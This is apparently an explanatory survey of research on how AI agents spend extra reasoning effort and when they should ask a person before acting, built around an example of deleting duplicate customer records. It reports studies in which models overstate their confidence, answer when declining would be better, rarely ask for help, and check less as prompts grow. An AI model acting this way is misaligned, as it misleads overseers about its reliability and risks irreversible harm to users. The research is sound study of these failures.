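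They suggest that different wordings may have split the votes for the same action. For example, if nine of twenty proposals are to press the correct button but describe it in three different ways, with three votes each, a wrong action with five identically worded votes would win. Lee and colleagues used a model to group equivalent proposals, but it could miss some.

### Adding effort where proposals disagree

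An agent can call an *arbiter* instead of counting votes. The arbiter is a model that reads the web page and the list of proposals and chooses one. With five proposals per step, using an arbiter at every step raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, but on WebArena-Lite only from 42.4% to 42.8%.

The gain was probably small partly because the arbiter sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote. Runs in which this never happened succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 36.6% when it happened once and 29.6% when it happened more than once. Harder tasks might produce more of these disagreements, which could explain the difference, but the arbiter also did 4.4 percentage points worse than voting on tasks where proposals mostly agreed, and four to six points better where they varied more.

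Lee and colleagues' method, CATTS (Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling), therefore uses the arbiter only for disputed steps:

1. The agent proposes five actions.
2. A model groups the proposals that mean the same thing.
3. The program measures how widely the votes are spread, using either their entropy or the margin between the top two actions.
4. If the spread is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the most common action. Otherwise, the arbiter chooses.

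| Method | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among five | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

CATTS called the arbiter on roughly half of the steps, but this reduced token use by only 4% to 8% compared with calling it on every step, because the agent still made five proposals per step. Compared with a single proposal, CATTS raised the success rate by about nine percentage points and used four to five and a half times as many tokens. The table gives its results at the best threshold the researchers tried. Averaged over all the thresholds, its success rate on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. The researchers estimated that choosing the threshold from a tenth of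 the tasks would lower the success rate by at most about one point.

An agent can save more computation by making fewer proposals on easy steps. *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) describes a method called TrACE, in which the agent starts with two proposals and acts if they match. If they differ, it adds one proposal at a time until at least 75% agree or it reaches a cap of four or eight proposals. After an initial disagreement, at most two of the first three proposals (67%) can agree, so the agent always needs a fourth.

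On 50 school mathematics problems, TrACE with a cap of eight was right 84% of the time and made an average of 3.56 calls to the model. A fixed vote among eight was equally accurate but needed eight calls. In a simulated house where the agent had to find and move objects, TrACE made 65% fewer calls than the fixed vote:

| Method | Tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 36.7% | 5.9 |
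| TrACE, cap of four | 36.7% | 15.1 |
| TrACE, cap of eight | 36.7% | 16.3 |
| Fixed vote among four | 36.7% | 24.7 |
| Fixed vote among eight | 36.7% | 46.9 |

Making one proposal per step was the best choice for the household tasks, because extra proposals did not help. TrACE wasted fewer calls than voting, but it could not detect that all of its extra calls were useless. Sethi tested only one small model on 30 of these tasks, so a more capable model might benefit from extra proposals. A designer can find out whether theirs does by including a single proposal per step among the options compared.

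Both methods also miss mistakes that the model repeats in every proposal, as it might with the father and son who share a name and address.

### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

A larger model may avoid a mistake that a smaller one keeps repeating. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested the token-probability signals described earlier for ReDAct, a method in which a small model proposes each action. If the small model's uncertainty about an action is above a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and makes the final choice. The researchers set the threshold using 100 practice runs by the small model, aiming for an average of five calls to the larger model per task.

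ReDAct was tested on 400 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The small model was Qwen3-80B and the larger one was GPT-5.2.

| Which model chooses | Success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model at every step | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Larger model at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Larger model at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Larger model at every step | 78.3% | about $45 |

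ReDAct matched the larger model at about a third of the cost while using it for roughly 15% of steps. But calling the larger model at random produced 8.7 points of ReDAct's 12.5-percentage-point gain. Choosing the uncertain steps added the other 3.8 points. It also cost $2.10 more, because those steps tended to come late in a task, when the prompts were longer. In MiniGrid, a game where the agent must find a key and open a door, ReDAct reached 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for random calls and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

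The late calls also point to a weakness. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model became more uncertain as it got deeper into a failing attempt, so its uncertainty was partly a result of mistakes it had already made. An agent in a household game can often go back and try again, but if an agent is permanently deleting customer records, the warning has to come before the first wrong deletion.

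### Deciding when to make a new plan

An agent can also think several steps ahead and follow the resulting plan for a while. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of replacing a plan as

A_plan = E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)]

where V is the reward the agent can expect from following a plan, and E is the average over the new plans it might produce. The agent should make a new plan only if this benefit exceeds the cost. The cost includes tokens and time, but also the instability of changing course too often.

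To measure the effect of planning frequency, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B plan at every step, at various fixed intervals, or never. They tested it in a game where the agent explored a partly hidden network and in Crafter, where it gathered resources and tried to survive. The agent did best in both games when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network game, it backtracked most often when it planned at every step.

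The best interval between plans depends on the game, and the right moment to replan depends on what has just happened. When given instructions such as "plan only when necessary", the model often planned at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games in which the 70-billion-parameter model had planned every two to twelve steps. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded progress in the game and penalised the tokens in each plan.

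When training skipped the first stage and used only reinforcement learning, an agent that could plan did worse than one that only acted. After both stages, the small agent scored 0.387 in Crafter, about the same as the untrained larger model's 0.379, but generated 85% fewer tokens. Some of that reduction may come from the small agent's practice at the game, which the larger model didn't have, rather than from better timing of plans.

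Charging a model for its reasoning during training is an older idea. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward:

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × l(z)

Here x is the question, y is the right answer, z is the model's written reasoning and l(z) is its length in tokens. π is the probability the model gives to the right answer, with or without the reasoning, and γ is the penalty for each token. If the reasoning raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability was already 80% without the reasoning, the gain is zero and the reasoning only adds to the penalty.

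De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four pieces of reasoning for each question, kept those with above-average rewards and retrained the model on them. The retrained models used 23% to 45% fewer tokens than competing methods, at equal or better accuracy. But this reward measures how reasoning affects the answer to one question, and in a longer task the benefit of reasoning may appear several steps later.

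### Comparing short and long reasoning from the same point

Longer reasoning at one step may prevent an error that would take several later steps to repair, but it may also use up tokens that those steps need. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates both effects. In the paper's tests of app use and memory, the agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 decisions, and each decision can use a short allowance of 128 tokens or a long one of 1,024. Twenty short allowances total 2,560 tokens, and replacing a short one with a long one adds 896, so an agent that needs all 20 decisions can use at most six long ones.

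During training, the program saves the agent's complete situation at some point in a task, including its history, its memory and its remaining budget. It then finishes the task twice from that point. One run starts with short reasoning and the other with long reasoning, and both follow the same rule afterwards. The program records the final quality Y and the total processing C of each run, and calculates

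q = Y_long − Y_short

g = (C_short − C_long) / max(C_short, C_long)

A positive q means long reasoning led to a better result, and a positive g means it saved work overall, despite using more tokens at first.

Suppose the agent has to write the script that finds duplicate customer records. After short reasoning, the script mishandles empty fields and needs two repairs, so the task takes 12,000 tokens. After long reasoning, the script works the first time and the task takes 9,000. Both runs succeed, so q is 0, and the second uses 25% fewer tokens, so g is 0.25.

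A small neural network then learns to predict q and g from what the agent can see before it decides. This includes the task, the results of its tools, recent failures and unfinished work. When the agent is in use, it no longer runs both versions. It calculates

U = Q + λG − p_O × O − p_H × H

and reasons for longer if U is at least 0. Q and G are the predicted values of q and g, and λ, which is 0.05, determines how much saved work counts relative to quality. O and H measure the pressure on the budget, and p_O and p_H are prices that the network learns during training.

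O is the number of extra tokens in a long allowance divided by the number of tokens left, multiplied by the share of the remaining decisions that come after this one. If the agent would no longer have enough tokens for short reasoning at every later decision, H is the shortfall divided by the total budget. Both are 0 at the last decision, because there are no later decisions to save tokens for.

The table applies the formula to the script, with both prices at 0.05, their value at the start of training.

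| | Plenty of budget | Little budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens left | 8,192 | 2,000 |
| Decisions left | 20 | 10 |
| Predicted benefit, Q + λG | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| O | 0.104 | 0.403 |
| H | 0 | 0.021 |
| Charge for using the budget | 0.0052 | 0.0212 |
| U | 0.0073 | −0.0087 |
| Choice | Long | Short |

For the same predicted benefit, the agent reasons for longer only when it has plenty of budget. Some fixed rules can override this choice. In the app and memory tests, for example, the agent can use at most six long reasoning allowances, plus one more to recover from an error.

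### How much of PORA's lead comes from allocation

Yan and colleagues compared PORA with six outside methods and with the same agent using only short or only long allowances. In three of the tests, the agent answers questions about earlier conversations, which it has stored as labelled records (key-value memory), notes it can search by similarity (vector memory) or a running summary (recursive memory).

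| Test | Best outside method | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value memory | 44.5% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Vector memory | 49.7% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Recursive memory | 63.9% | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 73.0% | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 72.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 95.6% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

On key-value memory, PORA beats the best outside method by 32.9 percentage points, but the same agent with a short reasoning allowance at every step leads by 29.7 points. Deciding when to reason for longer adds only 3.2 points, or five of the 155 questions. Most of the lead comes from other parts of the agent, such as how it uses its memory. On recursive memory, the agent answers four more questions correctly when it always reasons for longer than when it decides when to do so.

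PORA's best result is with vector memory, where it scores 6.5 points above the better of the two fixed allowances, but even this difference could be due to chance. The 155 questions belong to five groups that share conversations, and with only five groups the researchers' significance test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.) After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values for PORA against the fixed allowances with vector memory were 0.25 and 0.31.

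Each memory controller also had only 24 pairs of runs to learn from. No run was repeated, so a single lucky success could change a label. In the second round of training for app tasks, long and short reasoning led to results of different quality in only two of the ten pairs.

The programming test gives better evidence, because the controller had 2,397 training examples from 400 earlier problems. PORA solved 93 of 126 new problems, while the agent solved 92 with long reasoning throughout and 86 with short reasoning. PORA used about half as many tokens as constant long reasoning, without a clear gain in success. On 500 mathematics problems, it solved two more than constant long reasoning did and made 31% fewer requests to the model.

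Yan and colleagues tested whether the controller had learned anything from the paired runs by training another on results shuffled among the programming examples. The new controller solved only 83 problems, but it also used about 286,000 tokens, compared with PORA's 506,000. It may therefore have done worse partly because it reasoned less, and not only because it chose the wrong moments.

The value of the learned prices is less certain. The researchers replayed 6,245 decisions from the app tasks with part of the formula removed. Removing the predicted gain in quality changed 2,951 choices, while removing the prices changed only 12. On vector memory, success fell from 81.3% to 72.9% when they halved the prices and to 76.1% when they doubled them. But it also fell to 75.5% when they doubled the agent's budget, which should have made the task easier. The controller may work well only with the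 budget it trained on, or these differences may be noise.

Results with other models were also weaker. With Microsoft's Phi-4 on key-value memory, PORA scored 32.3%, slightly below constant short reasoning at 33.5% and constant long reasoning at 34.2%. The study gives good reason to measure how reasoning affects the finished task, but only modest evidence that this controller improves success.

### Putting automated checks in order

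A check that takes little compute can help an agent decide where to reason. In PORA's programming test, the controller's inputs included whether a draft program had valid syntax and whether it passed the tests published with the problem. When Yan and colleagues removed these and a few related inputs and retrained the controller, it solved 82 problems instead of 90. An agent should therefore usually run such checks before it decides whether to think longer.

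If there are several checks, their order affects how much work the checking takes. Suppose the script for deleting records must pass three checks before the agent runs it on the live database, and the agent stops at the first rejection. For now, assume that the checks reject scripts independently of one another.

| Check | Cost | Chance of rejection | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | $0.01 | 10% | $0.10 |
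| Test on a copy of the database | $0.50 | 30% | $1.67 |
| Review by a second model | $0.40 | 10% | $4.00 |

Running the checks from cheapest to most expensive costs $0.01 + 0.9 × $0.40 + 0.9 × 0.9 × $0.50, or about 78 cents per script. Running the test before the review costs about 71 cents. The test is more expensive than the review, but it rejects more scripts, so fewer need the second check.

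The general rule is to divide each check's cost by its chance of rejection and start with the lowest result. To see why, take two checks A and B, with costs c_A and c_B and rejection rates r_A and r_B. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − r_A) × c_B, and running B first costs c_B + (1 − r_B) × c_A. A should go first if

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

The order of the checks does not affect which scripts get through, since each script must pass all of them. If speed matters more than money, the agent can run all three at once for 91 cents.

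Real checks often overlap. If the test on the copy rejects every script with a syntax error, the syntax check catches nothing extra. It is still worth running, because it costs one cent per script and saves an average of five cents by avoiding the 50-cent test on 10% of scripts. But the designer should then recalculate the test's rejection rate for scripts that have passed the syntax check, which falls from 30% to 20/90, or about 22%.

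Even when checks are in a good order, whether each is worth including depends on how much damage it would prevent after the others have passed. In the earlier example, a fault that wrongly deletes 50 rows does $50,000 of damage if the deletions are permanent and $1,000 if they are recoverable. The 40-cent review is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a fault by at least 0.0008 percentage points for permanent deletions, or 0.04 points for recoverable ones. Both figures leave out the cost of rejecting good scripts.

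### Letting the user or the model set the effort

Companies that sell access to models also let users influence how long a model reasons. In 2025, according to Gema and colleagues, users of Anthropic's Claude models could set a maximum number of reasoning tokens or turn reasoning off. OpenAI's o-series models had low, medium and high settings but no way to turn reasoning off. The researchers also used phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink" from the Claude Code documentation.

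Models reasoned for longer when researchers used these settings to ask for more, but the requested and actual lengths were only modestly related. A setting that stays the same for a whole task also gives the model the same reasoning allowance for reading a schema as for deleting a table. To divide effort between steps, the program that runs the agent has to change the setting between calls or leave the decision to the model.

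*ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) lets a controlling model decide how many times to attempt a question. The controller sends the question to a solver, which works on it from scratch. After seeing the solution, the controller can request another independent attempt or give a final answer. The user chooses how much evidence it should require. At low effort, two solutions that agree may be enough. At medium effort, the controller looks for agreement between different methods, and at high effort it needs further cross-checks. Moving from medium to high effort made answers 1.5 to 1.8 times as expensive on three of the four tests, but only about 10% more expensive on the fourth, where solvers usually agreed quickly.

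With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both controller and solver, ATLAS answered 56% of a set of very hard questions correctly, at $1.59 per question. A single attempt scored 48%. A method that always carried out its full number of revisions scored 58%, so letting the model decide when to stop saved calls but did not give the best accuracy. Using Claude Opus, a stronger model, as the controller with the same solvers raised the score to 59% and lowered the cost to $1.50. ATLAS works on whole questions, and its results may not carry over to the separate steps of an agent's task.

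A model's choice of effort can also depend on things unrelated to the problem's difficulty. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, or together with a second problem. The added material shortened their reasoning by up to 74%. On olympiad mathematics, the Shakespeare passage cut the average reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%.

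Shorter reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly. The 74% reduction came from Gemini 3 Flash on a set of science questions, where its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.7%. But the models mostly saved tokens by checking less. In one model, the Shakespeare passage shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. This matters for agents because their prompts usually grow as they work. In the customer-records task, the agent's prompt is nearly empty when it reads the schema and long when it deletes rows, so it might check least when a mistake would do the most harm. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the deletion decision to a fresh call that contains only the two records and the instructions.

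### Why difficulty is a poor guide to harm

Most of these methods give more effort to steps that are difficult or uncertain, and they define success as finishing the task. They seldom account for how much harm a mistake would do. CATTS, for example, uses the same threshold when an agent sorts search results as when it places an order.

Suppose the agent's proposals differ on which of two database columns to read. It has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong one, which would waste five cents of computing. Later, all its proposals are to delete a row permanently. There is a 0.5% chance that this is a mistake, which would cost $1,010. The expected loss is two cents for the column and $5.05 for the deletion. CATTS would call the arbiter for the column and let the deletion go ahead. If the arbiter costs three cents, calling it for the column can't be worthwhile, even if it is always right. For the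 deletion, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of error by only 0.003 percentage points.

PORA comes closer to measuring harm, because it follows each run to the end and counts the work of repairing mistakes. But its measure of quality includes only what the benchmark scores. A designer could replace that score with a dollar value that counts a wrong permanent deletion as a loss of $1,000. Serious mistakes may still be too rare to appear in the training runs. If each run included one deletion with a 0.5% chance of error, 24 pairs of runs would have only a 21% chance of including any wrong deletions. The designer would do better to estimate the stakes separately, as in the previous section, and multiply them by the chance of error before deciding which steps get more effort.

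## Deciding whether the agent should act or ask a person

A person can often supply a fact the agent can't work out, such as whether two customers with the same name are father and son. But each question takes someone's time, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose a question in the customer-records example costs $2 and the person who answers is always right.

### The basic threshold

Let e be the chance that a proposed deletion is wrong, L the loss if it is, and A the cost of asking. An agent that acts loses e × L on average. An agent that asks pays A and avoids the loss. It should therefore ask when e × L is greater than A, or

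e > A / L

| | Permanent deletion | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong deletion | $1,000 | $20 |
| Ask if the chance of error is above | 0.2% | 10% |
| Average loss from acting at a 0.5% chance of error | $5.00 | $0.10 |
| Gain from asking, after its $2 cost | $3.00 | −$1.90 |
| Decision | Ask | Act |

The formula uses the $1,000 loss, not the full stakes of $1,010, because a person who catches a wrong deletion prevents the loss but doesn't earn the company $10.

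Asking also has an upper threshold. If the chance of error is above 80%, fewer than one question in five would lead to a deletion worth $10, so asking would cost more than the deletions are worth. The agent does better to leave the row alone, which costs nothing.

For the 1,000 permanent deletions, asking about every row earns $7,950. The 900 clear rows have a 0.1% chance of error, below the threshold, and the 100 doubtful ones have a 4.1% chance, above it. Asking only about the doubtful rows earns $8,850, which is $358 more than running the $1 check on them. That advantage depends on the reviewer never making a mistake, but real reviewers do, and they get tired. If the company holds deleted rows for 30 days and notices every mistake in that time, the agent shouldn't ask about any of them, because even the doubtful rows' chance of error is below the 10% threshold that then applies.

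### When the agent's confidence is biased

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule in terms of p, the probability that the agent is right. If asking costs c_ℓ and a wrong action costs c_w, the agent should act when p is at least

τ* = 1 − c_ℓ / c_w

This is 99.8% for permanent deletions and 90% for recoverable ones.

Suppose the agent's estimate is always off by μ, so that it believes it is right with probability p + μ. It asks when p + μ is below τ*, or equivalently when p is below τ* − μ. An agent that overestimates itself by half a percentage point asks about a permanent deletion only if p is below 99.3%. It would make the average permanent deletion, with p at 99.5%, without asking, for an expected loss of $5 when a question would have cost $2. An agent that underestimates itself by half a point never believes it is more than 99.5% sure, so it asks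 about every permanent deletion, even when p is 100%. The same bias barely matters for recoverable deletions, because few decisions fall within half a point of the 90% threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in an agent's estimate of its own accuracy, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The proof assumes that the bias is the same for every decision, but real biases vary. They inferred GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed decisions to a person. The average estimate was 80%, close to the true 78%. But the estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one group of decisions about toxic comments, so no single correction would fix both.

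### What a clarifying question is worth

The basic threshold covers one proposed action and one question about it, but an agent with an unclear request may have several of each to choose from. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the value-of-computation formula to this choice, treating a question as the computation and the person's answer as its result. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. When no question is worth that burden, it acts.

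Suppose an agent merging two records is 70% sure which of two addresses the company wants to keep, and 70% sure which of two formats the company wants for the log file. The right address is worth $50 and the right format 10 cents, so an answer about the address is worth 0.3 × $50 = $15 and an answer about the format is worth 3 cents. If a question costs $2, the agent should ask only about the address. An agent that asked whenever its confidence was below 90% would ask about both.

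Dong and colleagues had a language model supply the probabilities. The model listed the user's possible intentions with a probability for each, predicted how a user with each intention would answer a question, and updated the probabilities after each imagined answer. They allowed only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that the model could go through every possible answer.

The value-of-information rule was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The agents had to identify an animal from 100 candidates, choose among 15 diseases, recommend flights based on a user's past choices, and shop online from requests with details removed. The other methods tested were asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, asking when the model was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best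 of these in 18 of 20 comparisons.

The table gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animals and diseases. Giving the correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as naming the correct animal.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best rival | The best rival's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident |
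| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Ask five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Ask nothing |

The best rival method changed with the penalty for asking, and the researchers had to search for its best setting each time. The value-of-information rule needed only the size of the penalty. But a rival beat it at the two highest penalties, and at 0.20 it did worse than an agent that never asked. If the model's probabilities had been accurate, the rule would have asked only questions whose benefit outweighed the penalty on average. The rule probably fell short because the model overestimated how much it would learn from the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases, where the rewards were largest, than for animals.

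### Searching again or asking

An agent may be able to find the missing fact itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that needs one fact, which is in the available records with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

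This chance falls with each failed search, because each one makes it less likely that the fact is in the records. With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance falls from 30% for the first search to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% for the next five.

The person is available in each period with probability a. The agent incurs a penalty of w for each period of delay, c for each search, κ for interrupting the person with a question, and η for the time the person spends answering. A question stays open until the person gets to it. The agent can keep searching in the meantime and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

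Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with nothing else to do needs only two thresholds, both on the number of failed searches. One determines when it sends the question. The other determines when it stops searching while it waits. Once the question is open, another search is worthwhile in a period when the person is unavailable if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the person's answering time and an average wait of 1/a periods. This saving does not include the interruption, because the agent has already interrupted the person.

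In the paper's example, w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. An agent that has already asked keeps searching until five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting:

| Cost of interrupting (κ) | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If interrupting the person would disrupt them little, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it would disrupt them a lot, the agent should keep searching even after five failures, because one success would still make the interruption unnecessary.

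An agent may do better to ask sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose one search is enough to show whether the fact is in the records, the chance that it is there is 50%, and κ is 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails. An agent with one period of other work should ask immediately, because it can do that work while the person answers, whereas searching would delay it. Compared with searching first, asking immediately raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% but lowers the total cost. A company that judged its agents by how seldom they asked would discourage them from asking early.

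The model assumes that the designer knows p and α and that every answer from the records or the person is correct. The designer could estimate p and α from past tasks by recording how often agents found such facts and how many searches they needed.

### When in a task a question helps most

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much missing information helps an agent when it arrives at different points in a task. They ran four models on 84 task variants whose instructions left something out, for more than 6,000 runs in total. In some runs the agent had the missing information from the start, and in others it never got it. In the rest, the information arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual length of a fully informed run. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the timing didn't depend on whether they noticed that something was missing.

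The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts. The tool tasks took 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs took up to 121.

| When the information arrived | Goal missing, tool tasks | Data source missing, tool tasks | Goal missing, code repair | Data source missing, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
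| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. In code repair, late information helped a lot, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but none of the code-repair results fit that claim. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little.

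An agent should therefore settle what the user wants before it starts. For the customer records, this means asking whether to delete duplicates or merge them before writing the script. But an agent can't ask about everything at the start, because it may not know what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with gaps in the instructions. The model resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could read only the request. An agent has to explore before it can ask some questions, and this is usually safe if it only reads.

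Models did not choose good moments to ask when left to decide for themselves. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask freely in 300 simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of the tasks, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Whether models apply the threshold themselves

A model could know the consequences of each choice and its own chance of error and still not use them to decide. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one condition, right answers and refusals both scored zero and wrong answers lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. On hard science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

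The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the science questions with pure gambles under the same scoring, the models refused the gambles 93% to 99% of the time. They failed only when they had to answer a question, judge their confidence and weigh the payoffs at the same time.

Wu and colleagues then split the work into three separate calls, for the answer, the confidence and the decision. When a wrong answer lost eight times as many points as a right one gained, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31. The same method raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, from −1.41 to −0.23. These improvements were large, but refusing every question would have scored 0. When wrong answers lost few points, splitting the work lowered scores, because the models refused questions on which even a random guess was worthwhile.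 In that case a designer should remove the option to refuse.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more cautious when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining to answer earned 0, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100. As λ rose to 100, the models kept answering nearly every question, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

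Models also vary widely in how cautious they are by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case. They then estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would act half the time and escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. For Qwen3.5, the smaller model had the lower threshold, at 56% against 81%. A designer therefore can't predict a model's threshold from its size or maker, and has to measure it.

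They also tried to correct the model's threshold for acting. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the model should act only when the accuracy is at least 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

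Fine-tuning worked better. After training on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of asking, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, including on films, which were not in its training. Without the accuracy in the prompt, the model made one up, usually 75% to 85%. It was still right about 84% of the time across all the cost ratios, but only 48% to 68% when an error cost four times as much as asking. The model learned the rule but not how to estimate its own chance of error, and for most real steps nobody can write that figure in the prompt.

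### Applying the threshold outside the model

A designer can have the model state its confidence and let an ordinary program apply the threshold. Wang, Zhou and their co-authors recalculated their results this way for ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, with penalties of 10 or more for a wrong answer. All ten models improved. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. None reached 0, the score for declining every question, because they had stated high confidence in many wrong answers.

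The method works better with a more informative confidence score. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested it on tickets sent to a company's computer help desk. A correct automatic assignment had no penalty, passing the ticket to a person had a penalty of 1, and a wrong assignment had a penalty of 5. A simple statistical classifier trained on 33,486 tickets had an average penalty of 0.763 per ticket when it assigned every ticket. Passing tickets below 60% confidence to a person lowered the average to 0.472 and cut wrong assignments from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets.

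The basic formula would put the threshold at 1 − 1/5 = 80%. Gupta found the 60% threshold by comparing costs on separate tickets. You would expect this gap if the classifier was right more often than its scores suggested. A designer can correct for bias this way without knowing how large it is.

A threshold can't help if the confidence score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. When Gupta gave GPT-4o-mini a few examples and asked it to assign tickets, it stated 100% confidence every time and was right 45.9% of the time. Recalibration changed every score to 48%, which was closer to the model's actual accuracy but still did not separate good assignments from bad ones. With the threshold at 80%, seven of eight combinations of model and prompt passed every ticket to a person, and the eighth assigned 19 of 1,000 itself. These models had seen only category names and at most 24 examples,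 so the comparison shows the value of a good confidence score more than the limits of language models.

### Noticing that something is missing

A confidence threshold is no use to an agent that doesn't realize it lacks a fact. HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice such gaps, using 300 programming and database tasks in which three to five necessary details have been removed, made vague or contradicted. For example, a request might mention "quick pit stops" without defining how short they have to be. The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies a detail only when asked about that particular gap.

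In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues reported that models did much better with full instructions than when they had to ask. The table shows the share of tasks that models solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, full instructions | Database, had to ask | Programming, full instructions | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
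| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

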